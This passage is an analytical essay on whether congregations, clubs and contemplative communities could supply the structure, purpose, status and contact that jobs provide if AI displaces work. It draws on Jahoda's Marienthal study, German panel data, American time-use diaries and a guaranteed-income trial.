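# Religious and civic institutions as sources of meaning after widespread automation

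## What does a job give people besides pay, and what could AI take away?

Besides providing an income, paid work shapes much of most adults' lives, including when they get up, whom they see during the day and what they say when a stranger asks what they do. Work-based identity is the part of a person's sense of who they are and where they stand in society that comes from their job. If artificial intelligence (AI) took over a large share of paid work, governments could in principle replace the wages, but it is much less clear what would replace everything else. Churches, mosques, clubs, lodges and monasteries are obvious candidates because they gave people company, standing and a calendar long before most people had employers. It is still an open question how much of what jobs now provide these institutions could replace.

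In 1930 the British economist John Maynard Keynes warned that an end to scarcity would leave mankind "deprived of its traditional purpose". Some took comfort in the idea that machines mostly took dull jobs, which O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) tested against 417 occupations in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. On 2013 estimates of automation risk, the jobs most open to automation were also the ones people found less satisfying and less meaningful. On 2023 estimates, which take in large language models, this pattern weakens or even reverses, and teachers, therapists and senior executives are now among the exposed. Exposure here means that software could do many of the tasks in a job, not that anyone has lost that job.

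So far, the labour market shows nothing like mass joblessness. US unemployment stood at 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls shrank by 6,000, HRD America reported that December. The evidence on young workers is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In October, the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but with no discernible drop in total headcount. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring was also down in jobs with little exposure, which suggests that something besides AI is at work. If automation is displacing workers at all, it is doing so unevenly, with some people losing their jobs while most others keep theirs.

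### Five benefits and a dispute about money

The standard account of what a job provides comes from Marie Jahoda, a social psychologist who studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large employer, a textile factory, closed during the Great Depression. Jahoda called pay the manifest benefit of work because it is the one people have in mind when they take a job. She called five other, unintended benefits latent, and *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) describes each. Work gives structure to the day, the week and the year. In Marienthal, once the factory no longer set their hours, people squandered their free time, which became a "tragic gift". Work brings regular social contact with people outside the family. It gives people a collective purpose, the feeling of being useful to others in something larger than themselves. It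 gives them status, because almost any job earns more respect than having none. It also keeps them regularly active, and Jahoda thought most people would become less active without goals set by others.

Jahoda also argued that employment was the only institution in modern societies able to supply all five in sufficient amounts, and that hobbies or volunteering could usually fill only part of the gap. Much of her reasoning was about compulsion. People go to work even when they don't feel like it because they need the wage, and no hobby compels them in that way. If she was right, clubs and congregations are poor substitutes for jobs.

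However, Jahoda's own theory allows for other institutions to meet these needs. Burchell and Wood write in *Unemployment and well-being* that she regarded the five needs as permanent features of human beings, which societies without employment had met through "rituals, religious and community practices". If so, employment took over a role that religion and village life once filled, and they might fill it again. Burchell and Wood doubt that the needs are permanent. School, family and employment may train people to need a timetable and a title. In that case, a generation that grew up without jobs might miss them less.

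The psychologist David Fryer argued against Jahoda in 1986 that unemployment harms people mainly by taking away the manifest benefit of work, which is pay. He said that without money people cannot plan or act on their plans, and that this loss of control over their lives wears them down. He also faulted her for treating all jobs as good for people, whatever their quality. Jahoda conceded some ground and came to count personal control as an implicit sixth benefit. Some of her own evidence also supports Fryer's view about money. The unemployed people she studied in Monmouthshire, Wales, in 1937–38 suffered much less distress than those in Marienthal, which she attributed mainly to the size and permanence of their unemployment benefits. The evidence on job quality is more favorable to Jahoda. In *The need for work*, a study of 998 Germans, even unskilled manual workers reported more time structure,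 social contact, collective purpose and activity than people without jobs.

If Fryer is right, a generous guaranteed income would repair most of the damage from job loss, leaving little for churches and clubs to do. Jahoda's view implies that much of the loss would remain even with that income.

Creed and Macintyre (2001), in *The relative effects of deprivation of the latent and manifest benefits*, tested the two accounts against each other by surveying 248 unemployed people in Australia about their well-being, financial strain and access to each latent benefit. Financial strain accounted for the largest share of the differences in well-being, followed by status, time structure and collective purpose. Creed and Macintyre wrote in their abstract that all the latent benefits contributed significantly, but *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reports that social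 contact and regular activity were not significant predictors. Because the study surveyed people only once, low well-being may also have affected how they described their daily lives.

Larger pools of data have softened the result on social contact without overturning it. Paul and colleagues combined 106 studies, and their estimates for each benefit were these:

| Benefit | Gap between employed and unemployed people | Independent link with mental health |
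|---|---|---|
| Pay (financial situation) | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Regular activity | 0.51 | 0.03 |

Both columns use standard deviations so that different survey scales can be compared. The right-hand column shows how much better mental health tends to be when people have one standard deviation more of a benefit and the same amount of the other five. Pay has the largest figure, followed closely by purpose, time structure and status. Together, the six benefits explain only 19% of the variation in mental health. The figures are correlations, mainly from Australia, North America and western Europe, and the gaps vary between studies. *Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment*, a large German survey, found a particularly small gap in time structure.

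In *The Benefits of Work*, Aitken, Cannon and colleagues (2023) pooled results from 69,723 people and reached a similar compromise between Jahoda and Fryer. They looked separately at life satisfaction, which is how people rate their lives as a whole rather than their mood on a given day. Only three things helped explain why unemployed people rate their lives lower: less collective purpose, lower status and more financial strain.

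*Artificial Intelligence, Job Loss, and the Psychiatric Significance of Work* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) dismisses a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, because it meets only one of the six needs that work meets. This common criticism is accurate but looks too harsh, because that need has the strongest link with mental health of the six. The common remedy of offering jobless people company through a church or club looks too simple, because company seems to be one of the smaller parts of what they lack. European surveys that Chan and colleagues review suggest that unemployed people do not necessarily see less of friends and family, and that when they drop out of clubs and outings, shortage of money is a large part of the reason. An institution that hoped to stand in for a job would have to make its members useful, hold them to a timetable and give them some standing.

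Jahoda was most pessimistic about whether any unpaid institution can provide the latent benefits of a job, and the data of Paul and colleagues give some grounds for thinking her too pessimistic. Most students are not paid to study, but students reported only slightly fewer latent benefits than employed people, and clearly more time structure than unemployed people. Homemakers did not differ significantly from employed people. Paul and colleagues reply that education imitates work and leads to it, and that many homemakers today are on leave from a job they will return to. This is a reasonable objection, but schools still impose hours and tasks on people without paying them to attend.

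### What workers say they would do

In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Denmark, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling organisation More in Common ran the fieldwork in June and July 2026, with support from Google DeepMind. Workers rated the importance of pay, benefits, purpose, learning, belonging, recognition and other aspects of a job, and Jacobs sorted 6,224 of them into four profiles according to what they rated highest.

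A third of the workers (33%) had an Intrinsic profile, meaning they cared most about purpose, learning or contributing to society. Another 26% were Transactional and put pay and benefits first. The 23% with a Community profile valued belonging and the chance to meet people, and the 17% who were Status-Driven valued recognition. The mix changed little with income, and manual and service workers cared about things other than pay roughly as often as office workers did.

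The figure of nearly three quarters overstates how many workers are motivated mainly by something other than money. About a third of the classified workers gave their highest score to two or three kinds of reward at once, and Jacobs broke such ties in favour of the rarer answer. Pay and benefits received the top score most often, so they tended to lose these ties.

Jacobs also asked workers whether they would leave their jobs for good in exchange for a guaranteed income, starting at 60% of their current salary and rising in steps to 120%. Around three quarters would leave for their full salary or less. A fifth of the 7,106 workers still refused at 120%. The share who refused was lowest among Transactional workers, at 14%, and highest among Intrinsic workers, at 23%.

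The more relevant question for churches and clubs was how people would spend their time if they lost their job and received a basic income. People could choose several activities. Among Intrinsic workers, 57% chose volunteering or caregiving, as did 51% of Community, 46% of Transactional and 45% of Status-Driven workers. Leisure was by far the most popular among Transactional workers, at 79%, while 55% of Status-Driven workers said they would look for another job or start a business.

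Taken at face value, that is a very large number of people willing to help. But these are stated intentions, and answering did not require anyone to give up a job. The category also combines voluntary work with looking after relatives, so we cannot tell how many people would run a food bank or sit on a parish council. The Indian respondents, who took part online, were far more urban and educated than their country's workforce.

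Lottery winners come closer to a real test, and at first they seem to behave quite differently. In the American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues review, 85% to 89% of winners kept working. The average prize was just under $400,000 in the Swedish study and $7.2 million in one of the American ones, in 2026 dollars. Winners tended to use the money to cut their hours or take a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time. Those who saw work as central to their identity were the most likely to keep working.

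Lottery winners probably differed from Jacobs's respondents in large part because the terms of the offer were different. Winners keep the prize even if they continue working, whereas Jacobs's respondents had to quit to get the income. Smaller prizes also would not cover a lifetime's salary. I would give more weight to what winners did than to what survey respondents predicted, but both groups could choose to keep their jobs, and automation could remove that choice.

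### Why some people without jobs do well

Many people already live without a conventional job, and their well-being varies widely. In a narrative review, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners, citizens of Gulf states with well-paid public-sector posts, and spouses who depend on a partner's income. They chose studies by judgement, preferring those that follow people over time or use natural experiments, and do not claim to cover everything.

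Unemployed people fare worst. Their day-to-day mood is often much like that of employed people, because they spend less of the day on tasks they dislike, but their life satisfaction and mental health fall. Some of the best evidence comes from studies of workers who lost their jobs because a whole plant closed, not because of their own conduct. Despite Denmark's robust welfare state, such workers there had a death rate 79% higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11% higher twenty years later. Job loss also raised their risk of suicide and of death or hospital treatment for alcohol-related disease. These causes overlap with what the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton call deaths of despair, which are deaths from suicide, drug poisoning and alcoholic liver disease.

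Retirees, by contrast, mostly report high life satisfaction, and Chan and colleagues trace the difference to three factors, one of which is choice. Mothers at home who wanted a job, for example, adjusted worse than those who didn't want one, and worse even than mothers who worked out of financial need but would rather have been at home. People also need to stay free to change their minds. A spouse who lives on a partner's income may find it hard to leave, and anyone who relied on a single congregation for both material help and social standing would face the same danger.

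How much people lose with a job also depends on whether they can get its benefits besides pay elsewhere, such as from volunteering, hobbies or a state-provided job. Even an hour or two of volunteering a week is associated with measurable gains among older adults.

The remaining factor is social context, which includes safety nets and the norm to work. This norm is the shared expectation that an able adult should have a job. Plant closures raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones, who have stronger safety nets and different attitudes to work. Across 29 studies, unemployment did more harm in countries with a stronger norm to work. A British study found that unemployment hurt less when a person's partner, the rest of their household or people of the same sex in their region were also out of work.

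Uneven displacement would therefore be harder psychologically than its smaller scale suggests. The norm to work would persist, and people who lost their jobs would feel it while their neighbours still went to work. If few people had jobs, the norm might fade, and much of the distress might fade too. This extrapolates from households and regions to a kind of society that has never existed, and the Danish data give a reason to doubt it, because job loss raised mortality more where local unemployment was high.

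Chan and colleagues conclude that cash alone would be "highly insufficient". They left trials of basic income out of their review, so they inferred this from people in other circumstances. Their case for alternative sources of purpose and structure is stronger, but we learn little from it about which institutions could provide them at scale.

### What congregations, associations and contemplative communities might supply

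A congregation is a local religious body that meets regularly, such as a church, mosque, synagogue or temple. A voluntary association is a group that people join by choice and largely run themselves, such as a club, lodge, union branch or volunteer fire company. A contemplative community, such as a monastery, organises its daily life around prayer, meditation or sacred study. Each may provide some of the benefits of work on Jahoda's list. This is a hypothesis based on how these bodies operate, and none of the studies above tested it.

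Of the things a job gives people besides pay, time structure is the easiest to picture religious institutions providing. A weekly service gives the week a fixed point, and a religious calendar does the same for the year. In the United States, state "blue laws" that banned most commerce or labour on Sundays once helped keep the day free of other demands. But a service takes an hour or two, while a full-time job takes most of the waking week. A club that meets once a month provides even less structure. Only a contemplative community, with set hours for prayer, meals and chores, structures the whole day as thoroughly as an employer does.

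Of the things a job provides besides pay, collective purpose looks like the one that religious and civic institutions could best supply. A volunteer fire company and a congregation that runs a food bank both do plainly useful work. Religious bodies may also support purpose in life, the sense that one's life has direction and matters, which researchers measure with survey scales. Purpose in life is broader than collective purpose because a private goal can provide it. A monk or a student of scripture may have a strong sense of it without producing anything that outsiders would call useful.

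Religious and civic institutions are less certain to replace the status that a job gives. Members respect a club's treasurer, a church's deacon and a fire company's captain, but the number of these positions is limited, and that respect may count for little outside the group as long as people are still expected to work. The Status-Driven workers in the survey by Jacobs leaned towards new jobs and businesses, which may mean that they see unpaid roles as second best.

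All three kinds of institution provide social contact, but for jobless people, who they meet may matter more than how much contact they have. Unemployed people tend to socialise with others who have no job. A congregation that brings them together with employed members could widen their social circle, but it could also remind them every week of what they have lost.

Jahoda's point about compulsion applies again to regular activity, since nobody loses pay for missing choir practice. Associations have to rely on members' sense of duty to each other, which is probably strong in a volunteer fire company and weak in a book club. Contemplative communities can ask for much more because members accept a common rule when they join, but few people want to live that way.

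Even if all these matches held, membership could help in two different ways. It might bring a general benefit, leaving people better off whether or not they have a job. Or it might have a buffering effect, so that losing a job hurts members less than it hurts others. A survey in which jobless churchgoers are happier than jobless people who don't attend church fits either explanation, but it could also mean that happier people are more likely to go to church. To detect a buffering effect, researchers have to compare how much well-being falls among members and non-members when they lose their jobs.

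## When work disappears, do people turn to congregations and clubs or leave them?

Congregations and clubs mostly don't fill up when a factory closes, even though losing a full-time job frees about 40 hours a week. In the cases with the best records, people who lost their work went out less, spent more time at home or with people they already knew, and kept the memberships that gave them something practical. There are exceptions, and the evidence on clubs is much better than the evidence on churches.

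### Marienthal after the mill closed

Marienthal, the Austrian village on which Jahoda based her theory of what work provides, had been unusually sociable. Its 1,486 inhabitants ran about twenty organisations, including a theatre club, a wrestling club, a rabbit breeders' association and a cremation society, most of them tied to one of three political camps. The village was a Social Democratic stronghold where people read left-wing newspapers avidly (Migrant Knowledge, 2020). The textile mill then closed department by department between July 1929 and February 1930. Two years later, 367 of the 478 families had no one in work.

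Researchers from Vienna studied the village from November 1931 to May 1932, according to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*. In *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel describe their rule that nobody on the team should merely observe. Team members handed out about 200 pieces of clothing, held a free clinic and taught pattern design while taking notes. Lazarsfeld (1932), in *An unemployed village*, adds that students with different political views became organisers in the rival political groups. Some of the methods were rough. When a family's record of its meals looked suspiciously bleak, the doctor would accuse the mother of ill-treating her children to get her to defend herself by explaining how she really managed.

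The team also obtained membership figures from the clubs, loan records from the workers' library and newspaper subscription figures. These let them compare the village before and after the closure without relying on people's memories.

| Organisation or activity | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| German nationalist glee club, members | 1927–31 | −62% |
| *Arbeiterzeitung* (political daily), subscribers | 1927–30 | −60% |
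| German nationalist athletic club, members | 1927–31 | −52% |
| Workers' library, loans | 1929–31 | −49% |
| Social Democratic Party, members | 1927–31 | −33% |
| Children's Friends (socialist child welfare), members | 1927–31 | −25% |
| Workers' cycling club, members | 1927–31 | no change |
| Cremation society, members | 1927–31 | +19% |

Happy Childhood, a Catholic child welfare group, also grew considerably, though Jahoda and her co-authors give no figure. The three groups that held steady or grew all offered a material benefit. Happy Childhood ran a nursery school, and a small regular payment to the cremation society saved a family from ruin when somebody died. The cycling club helped members pay for the liability insurance that Austrian law required of cyclists. Few people could still afford the train, so a bicycle was the last way to reach places where there might be a job. Jahoda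 and colleagues concluded that membership had become "less a matter of conviction and more a matter of financial interest". A few men joined organisations on both sides of politics to collect charity from each, until their neighbours found out.

Jahoda and her co-authors did not think people left the other clubs because of the cost. The clubs had cut their fees for unemployed members to almost nothing, and the library had stopped charging for loans. The *Arbeiterzeitung*, a demanding paper, charged unemployed readers a special rate of four groschen a copy and still lost most of its subscribers. A lighter paper with the same politics cost ten groschen and lost only 27%. One leading local politician, who had read every line of the *Arbeiterzeitung* for years, admitted to now flipping through it and throwing it away.

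This argument is persuasive about newspapers but weaker about clubs, because poverty can keep people from taking part even when the fee is nominal. The Marienthal wrestlers, who were used to winning, could not field a full team at the district championship because they no longer had a suitable heavyweight and their middleweights were in poor condition. A boy of seven missed eight days of school because he had no shoes. Some families said they had given up even the newspaper to save money. People living like this had practical reasons to stay at home, even if a club waived its subscription.

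Some of the losses also had other causes. The glee club's members were mainly office staff from the mill, who moved away as soon as it closed. Most of the club figures start in 1927, two years before the closure, so part of the decline may have come before it. Emigration explains little, since only sixty people had left the country since 1930.

The library figures suggest that many people stayed but lost motivation. Jahoda and her co-authors attribute the fall in loans mainly to a fall in the number of readers, but their own figures contradict this. Loans per reader dropped from 3.23 volumes in 1929 to 1.60 in 1931, about as steeply as total loans, so the number of readers can hardly have changed, and the typical borrower was reading half as much. Similarly, the manager of the theatre club said that it was in no danger of closing, but that the actors had to be pushed into performing even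 though they now had far more time to rehearse.

The Marienthal study says little about religion. Most villagers were Catholic, but the village had no church, so they worshipped in neighbouring Grammat-Neusiedl. Jahoda and her co-authors could not get exact figures for the Catholic organisations because people from the surrounding countryside also came to the meetings. One official told them that attendance from Marienthal had declined much as it had elsewhere. They also wrote that the day the fortnightly relief money arrived had become "more important than Sunday".

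People still gathered for company, warmth and amusement, and to learn useful skills. One December evening 86 people were at the Workmen's Club. Most went home for supper, but some came back to sit around the stove and tell tall stories about poaching and ghosts until the club closed at eleven. About fifty women joined the pattern design course, and it was so popular that the team extended it. Political commitment was harder to sustain. Only seven of the 37 members of the Young Socialist Workers were unemployed, and when one of its officers lost his job, he resigned his post and gave up politics entirely.

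Political quarrels cooled as well, which Jahoda and her co-authors attribute partly to everyone being in the same situation. Private spite seems to have replaced some of these quarrels. Villagers sent the authorities 28 denunciations of neighbours for working while on relief in 1930–31, up from nine in the two years before, and nearly all of the increase was in accusations that proved unfounded. People who had themselves been out of work for weeks also helped feed the children of an alcoholic neighbour.

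Marienthal is relevant to automation because nearly everyone there lost their work at the same time. If unemployed people avoid clubs mainly because they feel ashamed beside neighbours who have jobs, Marienthal's clubs should have done fairly well. They did badly, which is a reason not to expect civic life to revive by itself once joblessness becomes normal. But the villagers were also very poor and did not know whether or when work would return, so their case doesn't show what they would have done with the same free time and a decent income.

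### American neighbourhoods and mill towns

In *When Work Disappears* (1996), a study of Chicago's poor Black neighbourhoods, the sociologist William Julius Wilson described another way joblessness can weaken local institutions. He argued that a neighbourhood where people are poor but employed is much better off than one where people are poor and jobless. As residents moved away and the share of adults without work rose, churches lost parishioners and money, and block clubs and community groups suffered too. In this account, an institution can decline even if jobless people still want it, because it has lost the wage earners who paid for it.

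Wilcox, Cherlin and colleagues (2012) used national surveys to study churchgoing among white Americans in *No Money, No Honey, No Church*. Among college graduates aged 25 to 44, the share attending services at least monthly fell from 51% in the 1970s to 46% in the 2000s. Among those who had finished high school but not college, it fell from 50% to 37%, and among those who had not finished high school, from 38% to 23%. Worse economic prospects partly explained the widening gap between the first two groups, as did changes in family life and in attitudes to premarital sex.

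This is consistent with people leaving church when secure work disappears, but it isn't direct evidence, because the surveys sampled different people each time and couldn't track whether those who lost jobs then stopped attending. Insecure work may also reduce attendance indirectly by keeping people from marrying, since unmarried people may feel out of place in congregations that revolve around couples with children. A church could then lose working-class members over a generation even if no one left right after a layoff.

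In western Pennsylvania, some religious bodies gained ground as industry declined. Lainey Newman and Theda Skocpol describe in *Rust Belt Union Blues* (2023) how unions there were once part of members' families, friendships and politics as well as their work. As the unions' role shrank, gun clubs and megachurches (very large Protestant congregations) partly replaced them. People still joined organisations, but these had different politics from the unions and no connection to a shared workplace.

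The economist David Beckworth found a broader exception in his work on American recessions between 1968 and 2004. Evangelical churches grew faster during downturns, while the older mainline Protestant denominations kept shrinking. But we can't tell from a denomination's growth figures whether the newcomers were unemployed, and recessions also frighten many people who keep their jobs.

### Following people through a plant closure

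Studies of towns cannot easily separate the effect of losing a job from everything else that happens when an industry leaves. Surveys comparing employed and unemployed people have a different problem, because withdrawn people may be more likely to lose their jobs and, since many people find work through acquaintances, may also take longer to find new ones. Unemployed people would then be less sociable on average even if unemployment had not made them so.

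Kunze and Suppa (2017), in *Bowling alone or bowling at all?*, used a German panel, a survey that returns to the same people every year, with data on about 34,600 adults aged 21 to 64 between 1991 and 2011. They compared each person's habits at different times, which removes the influence of lasting traits such as shyness. They also looked separately at people who had lost their jobs in plant closures, which hit sociable and unsociable workers alike.

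Workers who see a closure coming may leave their jobs early, and if those workers would also have withdrawn the most, the study understates the effect. The estimates are also imprecise because closures made up only about 0.4% of observations.

Respondents reported how often they did each of six activities, and Kunze and Suppa scored the answers as 1 (never), 2 (less than monthly), 3 (at least monthly) or 4 (at least weekly). The table gives the average score for each activity and the change when people became unemployed.

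| Activity | Average score | Change after a plant closure | Change, all unemployed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema, pop concerts, dancing, sports events | 2.05 | −0.075 | −0.068 |
| Theatre, classical concerts, lectures | 1.84 | −0.050 (weak evidence) | −0.033 |
| Volunteering in clubs or social services | 1.55 | −0.022 (not significant) | −0.009 (not significant) |
| Playing sport | 2.26 | +0.060 (not significant) | −0.008 (not significant) |
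| Meeting friends, relatives or neighbours | 3.19 | +0.087 | +0.036 |
| Helping friends, relatives or neighbours | 2.48 | +0.087 | +0.070 |

People who lost their jobs shifted from public activities to private ones. The shifts were modest. A fall of 0.075 would result if one person in thirteen dropped a single step, say from monthly cinema visits to occasional ones, and no one else changed. Kunze and Suppa call the effects substantial and calculate that, averaged across the six activities, they are about 80% as large as the effect of having a baby. But the increase in seeing friends accounts for much of that average. For the cinema and similar outings, losing a job through a plant closure had only about a third of the effect of a birth.

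The most relevant result here is for volunteering, where the estimated effect of unemployment is close to zero. For all unemployed people together, the estimate is precise enough to rule out a large change in either direction. The estimate for people who lost their jobs in plant closures is much less precise, and is consistent with a moderate fall or a small rise. Volunteering could in principle replace several things that a job provides, and unemployed Germans had far more time for it, but on average they volunteered about as much as before. In Marienthal, by contrast, most clubs declined. Kunze and Suppa did not include churchgoing among the six activities they studied.

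The drop in theatre and concert visits was too small to distinguish from zero in the first year of unemployment, but reached 0.09 among people who had been out of work for more than three years. Cinema visits also stayed down. People kept giving extra help to friends and neighbours, but the extra socialising faded. Part of this pattern may arise because people who stay unemployed for years differ from those who quickly find work.

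Kunze and Suppa also tested whether the social norm to work keeps unemployed people at home. If it does, the effect should be weaker where many people are jobless. They matched the survey to unemployment rates in just over 400 German counties. In a county with average unemployment, around 10%, unemployed people scored 0.09 lower than employed people on cinema and similar outings. Their estimates imply that the gap would shrink to about 0.03 where unemployment was ten percentage points higher. The evidence that the gap narrows as local unemployment rises is fairly weak for cinema and stronger for sport. For volunteering, local unemployment made no reliable difference.

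Shame is a plausible reason for the pattern, though tickets may also be cheaper in depressed areas. It would still be rash to extrapolate the pattern to places where most people have no work, because Marienthal was such a place and its clubs emptied.

Poor job prospects had a separate effect. People who thought their chances in the labour market were bad, whether or not they had a job, saw friends less often and went out less. They also volunteered slightly more, although the evidence for this is weak. The increase in volunteering fits the idea that some people look for a substitute for work when they stop expecting much from it, and is one of the few hints in these data that voluntary associations might gain from a lasting shortage of jobs.

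In the same survey, people who lost their jobs in plant closures became much more worried about their own finances, but no more worried about crime, peace or the environment. Kunze and Suppa take this as a sign that unemployed people concentrate on their own situation and neglect other things, rather than becoming gloomy about everything. The villagers of Marienthal seem to have been in a different state of mind, since most of them had stopped making plans. Yet both accounts help explain why a club that offered insurance or a nursery place kept its members when one that offered debate did not. Unemployed people who can think of little besides money and work are more likely to go where they can get help with either.

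### Is it the lost job or the lost money?

Income support would bring many unemployed people back to clubs and congregations if poverty keeps them away. It would help much less if they stay away because former colleagues no longer invite them along or because going out made sense only as a break from work.

The best evidence that poverty helps explain withdrawal from social life comes from comparing countries. Dieckhoff and Gash (2015), in *Unemployed and alone?*, used a 2006 survey covering more than twenty European Union countries. By a range of measures, unemployed people took part in social life less than employed people, and the gap was larger in countries where unemployment carried a greater risk of poverty. There was a similar gradient among individuals in Marienthal. In Lazarsfeld's early report, villagers classed as "unbroken", who still made plans and looked for ways to improve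 their position, had an average monthly income of 34 schillings, compared with 23 for those classed as "broken".

Neither comparison shows that money matters more than the job. Countries that protect unemployed people from poverty may differ in other ways that encourage people to go out, such as cheaper public facilities or less contempt for people on benefits. In Marienthal, hopeful people may have been better at finding odd jobs. Relief payments there also shrank the longer a person was out of work, so the poorest villagers had often been unemployed the longest.

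In the German panel, however, differences in current income could not explain why people went out less after losing their jobs. Richer people did go out more, but when Kunze and Suppa took household income into account, the effects of a plant closure barely changed. The fall in cinema visits went from 0.075 to 0.077, and the fall in theatre and concert visits from 0.050 to 0.051.

I doubt that this rules out poverty as a cause. Germany replaced a relatively large share of lost wages in the first year of unemployment, and a partner's earnings often reduced the loss further, so many of these households had not yet become poor. Current income also doesn't measure fear about future income. Someone who has lost their job but has as much in the bank as last year may sensibly stop buying concert tickets. The increase in visits to friends, which cost little, fits that explanation. So the two bodies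 of evidence are easier to reconcile than they first appear. Something other than immediate hardship keeps people at home even where benefits are generous, and hardship adds to the effect where benefits are meagre.

Attending a service is usually free, so if cost were the only obstacle, congregations should lose fewer jobless people than cinemas do. But a service is also a public occasion where people dress for others and expect to be asked how they are doing. Jobless people might avoid it for the same reasons they avoid other public places.

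### Where 40 freed hours go

Time diaries cover a whole day, so they show how much time people have to fill without work, which membership lists and survey scales do not. In Marienthal, Jahoda and her co-authors collected 80 of them. Unemployed men were up for about thirteen and a half hours a day, compared with seventeen for men with jobs, and had little to report for much of that time. One man's entry for ten to eleven in the morning reads, "In the meantime midday comes around," and for the next hour he wrote only "Empty". Women, who still had households to run, had far less free time.

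The largest modern study of this kind covers the recession that began in the United States at the end of 2007. *Time Use During Recessions* (Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis, 2011) uses diaries from 76,203 Americans aged 18 to 65, collected by the American Time Use Survey between 2003 and 2010. Simply comparing the years before and after the recession began would be misleading, because Americans were already doing less housework and enjoying more leisure each year. That comparison makes leisure seem to absorb almost 80% of the lost working hours, and housework almost none.

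They instead compared how the time spent on each activity changed in states where paid work fell more and in states where it fell less. A nationwide trend affects all states alike, so it doesn't distort the comparison. If paid work fell by one hour more in one state than in another and television watching rose by 0.12 hours more, television took up 12% of the lost hour. Because the categories cover the whole day, the shares add up to 100%.

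Applying those shares to someone who loses a 40-hour job gives the following week:

| Use of time | Share of lost work hours | Hours out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Housework, shopping, repairs, care of other adults | 31.3% | 12.5 |
| Sleep | 20.6% | 8.2 |
| Television | 12.2% | 4.9 |
| Other leisure, including hobbies, exercise, socialising and meals | 17.0% | 6.8 |
| Child care | 5.5% | 2.2 |
| Education | 5.1% | 2.0 |
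| Own medical care | 4.8% | 1.9 |
| Civic and religious activities | 2.0% | 0.8 |
| Job search | 1.0% | 0.4 |
| Informal paid work | 0.6% | 0.2 |

About half of the freed time goes to leisure, and two thirds of that leisure is sleep and television. Churches, clubs and volunteering together get about 47 minutes a week. That would fill little of a member's week, but a congregation would notice it. Americans in this age group spent only about two hours a week on civic and religious activities before the recession, so it would be an increase of about 40%.

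The 47-minute figure is also uncertain. In the recession years, the civic and religious share was −1.5%, which would mean about 36 minutes less for these activities per 40 hours of lost work. Over the whole period, the share was positive for women and slightly negative for men. The national averages imply a larger increase. In 2009–10, time for civic and religious activities rose about 0.18 hours a week above its earlier trend, while paid work fell about 2.1 hours below its own. At that rate, 40 lost hours would bring about three and a half more hours of civic and religious activity. Aguiar and colleagues have good reasons to prefer the comparison between states, but the spread in these estimates shows how little anyone can say about such a small category. The category also combines religious and civic activities, so a rise in one could hide a fall in the other.

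Scaling up to 40 hours is a bigger extrapolation than the table suggests. In the average state, paid work fell by only about two hours a week per person, an average across people who were laid off, people whose hours were cut and people who were unaffected. Someone with 40 extra free hours may not use the fortieth as they used the second. The estimate for job search is also uncertain. The published version of *Time Use during the Great Recession* (Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis, 2013) puts it at between 2% and 6%, or up to about two and a half of the 40 hours, while the shares for leisure and housework stayed much the same.

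People who have been outside the labour force for a long time seem even less likely to volunteer. In *Men Without Work* (2016), the political economist Nicholas Eberstadt found that American men of prime working age who neither have a job nor are looking for one spend a great deal of time in front of screens and very little on worship or voluntary work. Many report a disability or poor health, so they can do less than their free hours suggest. They also live in a society where most men their age work. But they have the free time that automation might give to many more people, and few have used it to join a congregation or club.

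### Does money change the pattern?

Most of these people had lost income along with their jobs, so their choices may reflect hardship more than free time. A large American trial of guaranteed income is a partial check on this. The research group OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The groups were assigned at random, so differences between them should come from the money.

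In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues found that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were two percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Their leisure time increased the most, with smaller increases in time spent on activities such as travel and managing money. The researchers found little sign that other productive activities made up for the reduction in paid work.

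Poverty therefore seems an incomplete explanation for the low civic share in the time diaries, since people with more money also spent most of their freed time on leisure. But an hour or so a week is little time for a new commitment, and most of the recipients who had jobs kept them. Leisure may also have been what they needed most, since a low-paid parent who gives up part of a shift is probably tired and may not want to join a committee.

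In Jacobs's survey, around half of workers said they would volunteer or care for others if a basic income replaced their job. The trial does not contradict this, because Jacobs's respondents were imagining life without any job, while the trial offered $1,000 a month for three years, which is too little and too brief for most people to leave work. Still, no group in these studies, with or without money, moved into voluntary work on anything like the scale Jacobs's respondents predicted.

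## Does belonging to a congregation or association soften the blow of unemployment?

Many people already belong to a congregation or club when they lose a job, though few join one because of it. Most studies that look specifically at religion find that it softens the blow of unemployment. They disagree about whether people have to attend services to benefit or only need to identify with a faith, and the effect disappears in some of the stricter comparisons. There is much less evidence on clubs and other associations.

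### Telling a general benefit from a buffer

An equation separates the general benefit of membership from its buffering effect:

life satisfaction = a + b(unemployed) + c(member) + d(unemployed × member)

"Unemployed" is 1 for people without a job and 0 for people with one, and "member" works the same way, so the last term counts only for unemployed members. The average life satisfaction of employed non-members is a. The general benefit of membership is c, the gap between employed members and employed non-members. Unemployment changes non-members' life satisfaction by b, which is normally negative, and members' by b + d. The buffering effect is d, so members lose less than non-members if d is positive and more if it is negative.

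The figures in this table are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10, with a = 7.0, b = −1.0 and c = 0.5.

| Invented example | Employed | Unemployed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-members | 7.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Members, no buffering (d = 0) | 7.5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Members, with buffering (d = 0.4) | 7.5 | 6.9 | 0.6 |

In the middle row, members and non-members lose the same amount of happiness when they become unemployed. Members are half a point happier both before and after, so a survey of only unemployed people would make membership look protective. If membership causes this difference, it is still a benefit.

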